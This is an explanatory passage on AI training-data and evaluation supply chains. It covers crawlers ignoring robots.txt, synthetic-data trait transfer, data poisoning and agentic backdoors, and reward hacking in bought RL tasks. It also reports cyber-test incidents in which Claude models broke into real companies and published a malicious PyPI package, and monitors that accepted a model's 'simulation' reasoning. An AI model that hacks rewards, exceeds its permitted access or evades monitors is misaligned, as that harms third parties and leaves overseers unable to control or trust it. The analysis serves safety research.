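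### Perplexity's unnamed crawler

In June 2024 Wired reported that a crawler linked to Perplexity, a search service that answers questions using web pages, was visiting Wired's site despite instructions in robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, denied ignoring such instructions. "We don't just rely on our own web crawlers," he said in Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*, adding that the crawler Wired had found belonged to a supplier. He would not name the supplier, citing a nondisclosure agreement, and answered "It's complicated" when asked whether he had told it to stop crawling Wired.

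Perplexity knew where this data came from and could have required the supplier, by contract, to respect robots.txt. The only contract term Srinivas mentioned kept the supplier's name confidential, which leaves site owners with nobody to complain to except Perplexity. Srinivas also said that the robots.txt standard is "not a legal framework". Compliance is indeed voluntary, which is also why a company's promise to comply matters.

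Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, later ran a test that Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. The company set up new sites that no search engine had indexed and instructed all crawlers to stay away. Perplexity still answered detailed questions about the sites, while ChatGPT stopped at the same instructions. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, another crawler visited disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare attributed three to six million of these disguised requests a day to Perplexity itself.

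Perplexity again pointed to a third party, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a firm that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's. It said it accounted for fewer than 45,000 of BrowserBase's daily requests. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has an interest in finding bad ones. Still, the dispute over volume doesn't explain how Perplexity could answer questions about sites that had told all crawlers to stay out. In August 2025 the Japanese newspaper publishers Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued Perplexity, alleging among other things that it had ignored robots.txt. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt (Fortune, 2025).

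The forum Reddit has gone furthest in challenging outside crawlers in court. Google and OpenAI pay to use its posts, and Reddit blocks most other crawlers. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that SerpApi and two other scraping firms got around this by copying Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity was a SerpApi customer. Reddit says it proved the link with data it could trace from Google's results to Perplexity's answers. It also says that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

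Perplexity answered that Reddit could not hold it liable for just buying scraped data, and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). In July 2026 a federal judge in New York let most of the case proceed under the American law against breaking digital locks. He found it plausible that Perplexity itself had broken the lock, because Reddit alleges that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran them through SerpApi's tool, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The judge decided only whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would amount to a claim. His ruling also leaves a buyer that just receives a finished file with a better defence than Perplexity has.

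The judge gave some weight to Reddit's delete button, which lets people remove what they have written about their health or families. A customer who buys scraped posts may keep them long after their authors have deleted them. In the same case, Reddit now faces antitrust counterclaims over its arrangement with Google (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*).

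### Brokers and leftover records

SerpApi's customers choose what to search for, but customers of a more typical data broker buy an existing collection and know only what the broker tells them about it.

Reuters reported in April 2024 that Photobucket, an image host popular in the 2000s, was in talks with several technology companies to license 13 billion photos and videos, for five cents to a dollar per photo. Photobucket relied on a change to its terms of service that gave it the right to sell uploads for AI training. Most of the people in those pictures had probably forgotten the site, and some had never used it. In December 2024, users sued Photobucket over its plans for their photos.

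Reuters also spoke to Defined.ai, a broker whose customers included Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft and which advertised its data as ethically sourced. One of its suppliers, an entrepreneur in Brazil, said he paid the owners of photos, podcasts and medical data 20% to 30% of what a deal brought in. For a developer that buys from Defined.ai, the entrepreneur is tier two and the owners are tier three. If he misunderstood or invented an owner's consent, the developer would have to go through both Defined.ai and his business to find out. Brokers can check consent for their buyers, and a careful broker probably knows more about it than a developer that collects data with a crawler.

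Failed companies also leave data behind. The Pile includes a large set of emails by employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became public during a federal investigation, and researchers had already used them for years. Nobody sold them to AI developers. But the employees had written them to colleagues, and the bankruptcy left no employer with much reason to object.

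When a failed company's records are for sale, its creditors want the highest price, which works against privacy. American regulators intervened as early as 2000, when the bankrupt toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell customer records that it had promised never to share. An AI developer that bought such records would need to read the failed company's promises as well as the sale contract. California now requires registered data brokers to disclose whether they have sold personal data to developers of generative AI, which should make this market somewhat easier to study.

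### Amazon's million reports

A developer that lacks good records can still inspect the data. Inspection is most important for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to hold regardless of the licence. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* reports that Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 such images in LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers had been pointing out some of them on forums for months. LAION, the non-profit that maintained the dataset, took it offline, and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training.

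Amazon also compares web data with a database of known abuse images before training. In April 2024, it joined a voluntary agreement to keep such material out of AI models. The software reduces each file to a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and looks for matching codes. A loose setting also accepts near matches, which catches altered copies of an image but wrongly flags more files.

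In 2025 Amazon flagged 1,098,047 items, removed them all and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. The public then misread the numbers twice. In July 2025 the New York Times treated the first 380,000 reports as part of a surge in AI-generated images. The following January a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, found that none of the reports involved AI-generated material. The items were apparent matches to photos and videos of real victims, which gave the mistaken impression that Amazon had gathered hundreds of thousands of such photos and videos.

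After people reviewed the matches, Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in April that 4,376 were genuine. The other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

The scanner may still have had a low error rate. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, and if that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless file in 1,800. Genuine matches were far rarer, at roughly two per million files or fewer, so false alarms greatly outnumbered them. These errors hardly matter for cleaning training data, because a developer loses very little by discarding a million harmless pictures out of billions, but they matter a great deal to a child protection agency. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately chosen an over-inclusive threshold, but NCMEC had learned about the false positives only about a week before the story appeared,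 according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

The count of 4,376 would miss new abuse material, because matching against a database finds only images that someone has already identified. Companies other than Amazon also found such images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data from other sources in 2025.

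NCMEC's main complaint was that Amazon's reports did not show where the files came from, so nobody could trace an offender or get a picture removed. Amazon answered that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it lacked the details needed for an actionable report "because of the third-party nature of the scanned data", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

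This explanation is only partly convincing. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports lacked even the file or its hash value, and Amazon must have had both to find a match. In April, Amazon supplied web addresses "where available" for the confirmed images. It has not said how many of the 4,376 had one, so the source of some may be lost. For the others, Amazon either had the address all along or could work it out after a senator asked.

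By August 2026 Amazon had people checking matches from the public web before it reported them, and its reports included source addresses and file names, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. A web address takes up perhaps a hundred bytes, so a developer can easily store one with every image it collects. It is much harder to add the address years later, after the data has passed through several other holders.

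## What can synthetic data and bought training tasks carry into a model?

A useful record of synthetic data would include the name of the model that wrote it, the instructions that model received and the rules for discarding bad output. A source address doesn't help, because the model wrote the text to order. Suppliers also make training tasks to order. The buyer usually knows who sold them, but may not know whether the tasks' automatic graders reward the right behavior.

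### How a supplier makes synthetic data

A supplier of synthetic data chooses a generating model, prompts it many times and filters the results. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) did this on a small scale in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased each one 15 or 16 times. A third model scored every paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less, along with refusals and stray commentary, and used 10,000 of the rest for training.

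A commercial buyer may receive only the finished file. Its staff can read the text, count duplicates, search for phone numbers and check some of the answers, but they can't tell from the file which models the supplier used, what instructions it gave them, or how much data it filtered out.

Even so, synthetic data is often the more careful choice. A developer that wants its model to respond well to distressed customers could train it on real messages, but contractors might then read them. Having a model invent the messages protects those customers' privacy. Similarly, a supplier can ask a model for a new explanation of photosynthesis instead of copying one from a textbook. This reduces the risks of exposing private information and copying text but doesn't remove them, because the generating model learned from real people's writing and may repeat some of it.

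Having a model rewrite web text can remove some planted content. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions. But about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived, presumably because a faithful rewrite preserves the claim.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

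In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported, in *Subliminal Learning*, that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then trained another copy of the same model, the student, on what was left. According to Gisler and colleagues' summary, the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than it had before this training. Teachers trained to behave badly also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

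A teacher model's fondness for owls slightly changes the probabilities with which it picks every token (a word, part of a word or number), including digits. A student that began as the same model can imitate those changes most easily by shifting its own weights in a similar direction, which also shifts its taste in animals. Much of the signal is in the few tokens where teachers with different traits would choose differently. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of the effect disappeared when researchers left those tokens out of training.

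Gisler and colleagues used their paraphrases to test whether ordinary prose could do the same. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral one. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. An inspector reading those paraphrases would have found many accurate restatements of the insults. A second model checked the filtered paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

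*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits closer to the ones a safety team would worry about than a harmless liking for dolphins. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for male names. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

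Those two figures overstate the risk from a bought file, because the students learned from the teacher's text and also from its probabilities for each next token, which a supplier of text doesn't normally include. In the result closest to a purchase, a student trained on a skilled teacher's plain answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. A backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) also passed through text alone, but with 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

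There is a good case against worrying too much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on settings. LoRA saves compute by leaving the model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The trait transferred poorly if this addition was too small or too large, and it did not transfer when the researchers trained all the weights. The student's standing instructions also mattered. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions, close to its original 8.9%.

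Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get a trait to transfer while training all the weights, though in a very small model. The effect therefore seems real but unreliable. A buyer's tests could easily miss a trait that appears only under some instructions, and the trait could then appear in the product.

### When the buyer does not know which model made the data

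In the original experiments, the trait passed only between models built from the same base model, the trained network before any later adjustments. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

Tang and colleagues found exceptions by running thousands of small experiments. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than any student in the control group. When the two models had different designs, 14% did. The typical gain among those students was also smaller, at 2.5 percentage points compared with 35.3. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for commercial models.

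The most dangerous case for a buyer is when the model that generated the data shares a base with the model being trained, and the buyer can't tell this from the file. This may happen quite often, because suppliers want to generate data with the best model they can afford, which may well belong to one of their customers. If a supplier used Claude to write examples for Anthropic, Anthropic could be training Claude's successor on the output of a model from the same family. A start-up adapting Qwen would have the same problem if its supplier also used Qwen.

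Using a different base model does not give complete protection. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified the technique so that a hidden preference would pass between model families, and the preference survived all eleven data checks they tried. In three further models, its strength ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on the model and the preference.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Both steps require the supplier to name the model and keep it available. A developer can also examine its own model after training. Such audits sometimes caught the hidden preferences in Draganov's work, but they did worse when the preference appeared only in response to a password.

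### Data from a rival's model

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model may break the competitor's terms of service. Some suppliers therefore have a reason not to name the model that generated their data.

The largest public dispute so far began in February 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. TechInformed reported that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these exchanges with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic said it had identified those responsible from IP addresses,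 request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners.

A company that buys such text second-hand has none of that evidence. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, orders 50,000 worked accounting problems from a reseller. The reseller gets them from a smaller firm, which generated them with a model from one of Alder's competitors, in breach of that competitor's terms. The sales contract accurately calls the solutions "expert-reviewed", since an accountant looked at each one. If Alder has promised not to train on competitors' outputs, it breaks that promise when it trains on these problems, even though nobody has lied to it. Annotators who paste in a chatbot's answers can cause the same breach on a smaller scale.

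Alder's staff could search the solutions for phrases typical of a particular chatbot, but light editing would remove most of them. The rival is more likely to find out because it has records of who used its model, and it might complain before Alder knows there is a problem. Adobe's trouble with Firefly began similarly, when its upload form did not ask contributors which image generator they had used. A dishonest seller could still lie if asked, but a buyer could more easily hold the seller responsible for a false statement than for an omission.

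### A small number of malicious documents

A supplier's data may also contain material that someone has planted, which researchers call poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that 250 malicious documents were enough to affect every size, although 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This contradicts the usual assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text.

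They planted only a simple behaviour, which was producing gibberish in response to a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this does not prove 250 documents could teach a complicated behaviour to a much larger commercial model.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's commands on the user's computer. Malicious text made up 0.1% of the early training data, and all later training was clean. In the most successful version of the attack, the largest model misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer's usual checks would have missed the backdoor.

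Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They planted a preference for one company over another, and their larger models lost more of it in later training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the larger ones kept less than 15%. The two studies tested very different planted behaviours, and neither used a model anywhere near the size of current commercial ones, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a leading model would respond.

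Contractors mostly supply data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues found that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning too. They noted that attackers might infiltrate the contractors, though few people have studied how feasible that is. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for an AI agent, but with a higher threshold. The bad examples never had their full effect when there were fewer than 750 of them, even if they made up almost half of the data. For the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues studied, however, the share mattered instead of the number.

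Diluting a suspect batch with plenty of clean data would therefore help against some attacks but do little against others. In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models, so the results show that a malicious supplier could do harm but are not evidence that any supplier has done so.

### How a bought training task works

For Epoch AI, a research organisation, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the firms that sell to them. They describe a training task as a prompt and a grader, used inside an environment, which is the software in which the model can act. For example, the environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the task might be to build a table of revenue by region. The model tries many times, the grader compares each result with a reference answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well.

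Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. The buyer can inspect them more thoroughly than a file of synthetic text, because it often receives working software. Its engineers can read the grader and try to fool it, but they are less likely to know who wrote each task or whether that person used a chatbot. Competitors may also have bought the same task, since exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. A mistake in one popular grader could therefore affect several developers' models.

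The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, describes several cases from years of work training models, including Google's Gemini. In one, a customer service agent earns its reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so it learns to change the status without solving the customer's problem.

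An example shows why training makes this worse. Suppose a task asks the model to repair a function that counts the days between two dates, and the grader tests the function on three pairs of dates. The model makes eight attempts. Two repair the function, three hard-code the expected answers, and three fail. The grader gives the repairs and the hard-coded attempts a score of 1 and the failures 0, for an average of 0.625.

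A common training method rewards each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the average. Here, each repair or cheat gets +0.375 and each failure gets −0.625. Because there were more cheats than repairs, cheating is reinforced more in total (1.125 against 0.75) and will probably be more common in the next round. If the grader also tested a fourth pair of dates hidden from the model, the cheats would score 0. The average would fall to 0.25, so each repair would get +0.75 and each cheat or failure would get −0.25.

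### How many graders are faulty?

Auriel W calls broken environments from vendors a common problem but doesn't say how common. Commercial environments are mostly private, so the available figures come from public sets of similar tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks in which an AI agent types commands into a computer. The researchers asked three leading models to cheat, and the models fooled the graders of 409 tasks, or 22%. A model not asked to cheat might not look for those shortcuts, but training would reward it if it found one by chance.

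The result also depends on which model does the checking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks that involve fixing real software bugs. In 22.4% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Some of those differences were obscure, but in 21.8% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch went wrong on a case described in the bug report.

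Rajan also looked at data that researchers had already used to train a coding model. Every example in it had passed its tests, but 6.9% of the 873 that Rajan checked were wrong fixes. The share in a second public dataset was 5.4%. One wrong fix removed a security check from a login system, and another detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a prepared table. AI models made the final judgements with no human reviewer. Counting every fix that either of two AI reviews marked as wrong would raise the share in the first dataset to 10.5%.

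The nearest thing to evidence about a commercial supplier concerns SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of coding tasks that Scale AI released, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Broken tasks include those that reject good work as well as those that accept bad work, so this figure is not a rate of reward hacking. Tasks that Scale sells privately could be better, because a paying customer can send them back, or worse, because fewer people see them.

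How much harm faulty graders do is less clear than how often they occur. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half of the graders too lenient cut a model's real ability by 7 points. Rajan cites another that found a difference of only 0.2 points. For safety commitments, learned cheating is a bigger worry than a few lost points. Rajan also cites research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. Buyers use successful attempts at tasks as training examples for other models, so more than one model can learn to cheat from a single bad grader.

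Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning after a pause, but that some high-risk training environments would stay off until people had reviewed them. The following month it said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also builds its own environments, so these may not all have come from suppliers.

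Repairs also need checking. When Rajan had a model write new tests to close the loopholes, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix. Checking the 49 tasks for loopholes cost $14.36 in model use, less than a tenth of the price of a single low-end commercial task. A buyer could therefore afford to check every task for loopholes before paying for it, and again whenever it trains a stronger model that might find a new way to cheat.

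## Can safety evaluations be trusted when outside firms write or host the tests?

Like a training task, a safety evaluation has a prompt, an environment and a grader. Developers often get these from outside firms too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that partners offer more varied scenarios than one company could build alone. A specialist firm may know more about network security or virology than the developer does. Outside firms also have less reason than the developer to want a model to pass.

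A trustworthy result depends on both the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator has to keep its questions secret, and the developer must not train on the copies its servers receive during testing. Whoever hosts the test has to isolate it from real computer systems. The two firms must also have the same understanding of the setup, because one may write the model's instructions while the other runs the machines. The evaluator has to be free to report bad results, which usually depends on its contract with the developer.

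### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a security firm, builds and hosts hacking exercises for Anthropic. In these exercises, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network. Anthropic switches off its usual misuse filters for such tests to see what the model could do without them.

Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two firms, without explaining who had misunderstood what, and said that neither had noticed the open connection.

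Anthropic found the problem only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, in six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. It told Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

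Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as a target Irregular had invented. Over four runs, the model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, it eventually identified the company as real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the index that had carried the tampered versions of LiteLLM no more than four months earlier. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because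 the year on the computers was 2026.

An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it looked for others and broke into a third company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

Either firm could have prevented this by checking for internet access before the tests. Trying to load a web page from the test machines would probably have exposed the problem in seconds. Either firm could also have caught it sooner by watching the logs. Anthropic later admitted that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. With only six such runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample would have had a 94% chance of missing all six (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94).

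### What Anthropic found when it looked again

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during another of Irregular's exercises. Some of those exercises had therefore been connected to the internet, at least at times, for about six months before anyone noticed.

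Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic relied on one of its own models to find misconduct by others in the same family.

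In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

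The research model's decision to stop also looked less impressive, because the model continued the attack in most re-runs. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better instructions might therefore have helped with that model, since none of the original prompts had specified which systems the models were allowed to access.

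Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem, although it had left internet access on deliberately, as it normally did. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it. METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the incidents in late November, though that page omits some of METR's posts. Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July. For now, the public account of what went wrong rests mostly on Anthropic's analysis of its own models and supplier.

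### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic spent much of the spring improving its security, moving about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. In August it conceded that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them after asking partners to follow a set of practices.

By default, a test environment should now have no outside connection except to the model, and the partner should confirm this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that each challenge has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere, as the research model did. Software should monitor each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

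Even the wording of the prompt matters. "You do not have internet access" becomes false if somebody leaves a connection open, and a model that detects the connection may treat other statements as possibly false. The instruction "You should not access the internet" is clear whether or not a connection is open.

Monitoring may be the hardest part to get right. When Anthropic tested its newer tools on the incidents, monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Partners have good reason to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning, as the new practices require.

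Before July, Anthropic was giving its models a description of a supplier's machines without verifying it. The new practices address that problem, but in August Anthropic named no penalty for a partner that ignores them.

### Who owned FrontierMath

An evaluator can also run a test well and still leave people unsure what the score means. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

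OpenAI had paid for Epoch's math problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch explained in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said that Epoch had been wrong not to be more transparent, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept that agreement, but outsiders cannot inspect it because it was verbal.

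A developer can also benefit from access to the questions without training on them. It could test ten versions of a model on them and release the one with the highest score, or find that the model is weak at number theory and buy more training data on that subject.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's own test in December. The difference does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model on a different set of problems, possibly with more computing power. But customers could not buy the setup that had earned the higher score.

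Withholding solutions later helped Epoch check for memorisation. For a harder set called Tier 4, Epoch withheld the solutions to 20 of 48 problems. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had. A model that had memorised answers would have done better on the 28. The sample is small, but the result is better evidence against memorisation than a promise would be.

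### How test questions get into training data

Contamination can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model could solve 40% of the questions on a 200-question test without having seen the answers, but it has memorised the answers to 30 of them. It will get those 30 right and about 68 of the other 170, for a score of about 49%.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, searched popular training datasets for exact copies and close paraphrases of problems from HumanEval, a 164-problem coding test. They found between 8% and 18% of the test in large datasets such as RedPajama. They also found paraphrases of 21 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of synthetic examples generated by an OpenAI model. The model could have reproduced problems it had seen in its own training, without CodeAlpaca's creators copying the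 test. Developers usually screen training data for runs of words shared with a test, which misses paraphrases.

A developer that builds on someone else's model can inherit that model's memorized test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public mathematics test. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a newer test, published after the model's release, it completed none. A start-up that adapts this model could report an excellent MATH-500 score even if its own data contained no test questions.

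Some firms supply both training data and tests. LMArena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers, and it shares some of the resulting data with developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such gains can occur without a leak, because LMArena shares the data openly and visitors keep asking similar questions. LMArena disputed several of the paper's findings.

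Scale AI and Mercor sell training data and also publish tests. A company in that position has a reason to test the skills its data teaches, and the same experts may write material for both. This creates a temptation, but it is not evidence of misconduct. Such a company also knows what data it has sold, so it is well placed to keep that data separate from its tests. For its private leaderboards, Scale adopted a rule to feature a model only the first time its developer encountered the questions, because the developer could save the questions during the test.

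When a test is private, neither the developer nor the evaluator can easily check for contamination alone, because the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see training data that the developer keeps secret. A supplier who reuses a question could therefore spoil the test without either of them finding out.

### What "tested by a third party" leaves open

When a developer says only that a third party tested its model, the public doesn't know which version was tested, how much the tester saw, how long it had, who paid it or whether it could publish what it found.

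Access can vary even between two reviews by the same evaluator. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Sixteen days later, METR published a review of another section, for which Anthropic had also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic has given six METR employees office space and company equipment for METR's newer work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

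An evaluator with more access also has more to protect. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, it shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

The amount of time testers have affects what they can find. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. A tester with only three days might have found none and truthfully reported that.

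Evaluations are hard to fund independently because the developer is usually the only party with both the money and a reason to commission them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the sensible standard that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, though developers give it free use of their models.

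The consulting firm Accenture fits the standard less well. Anthropic announced in September that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, and Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet. Accenture could still do honest work, but its approval would be more credible if it had less business to lose by withholding approval.

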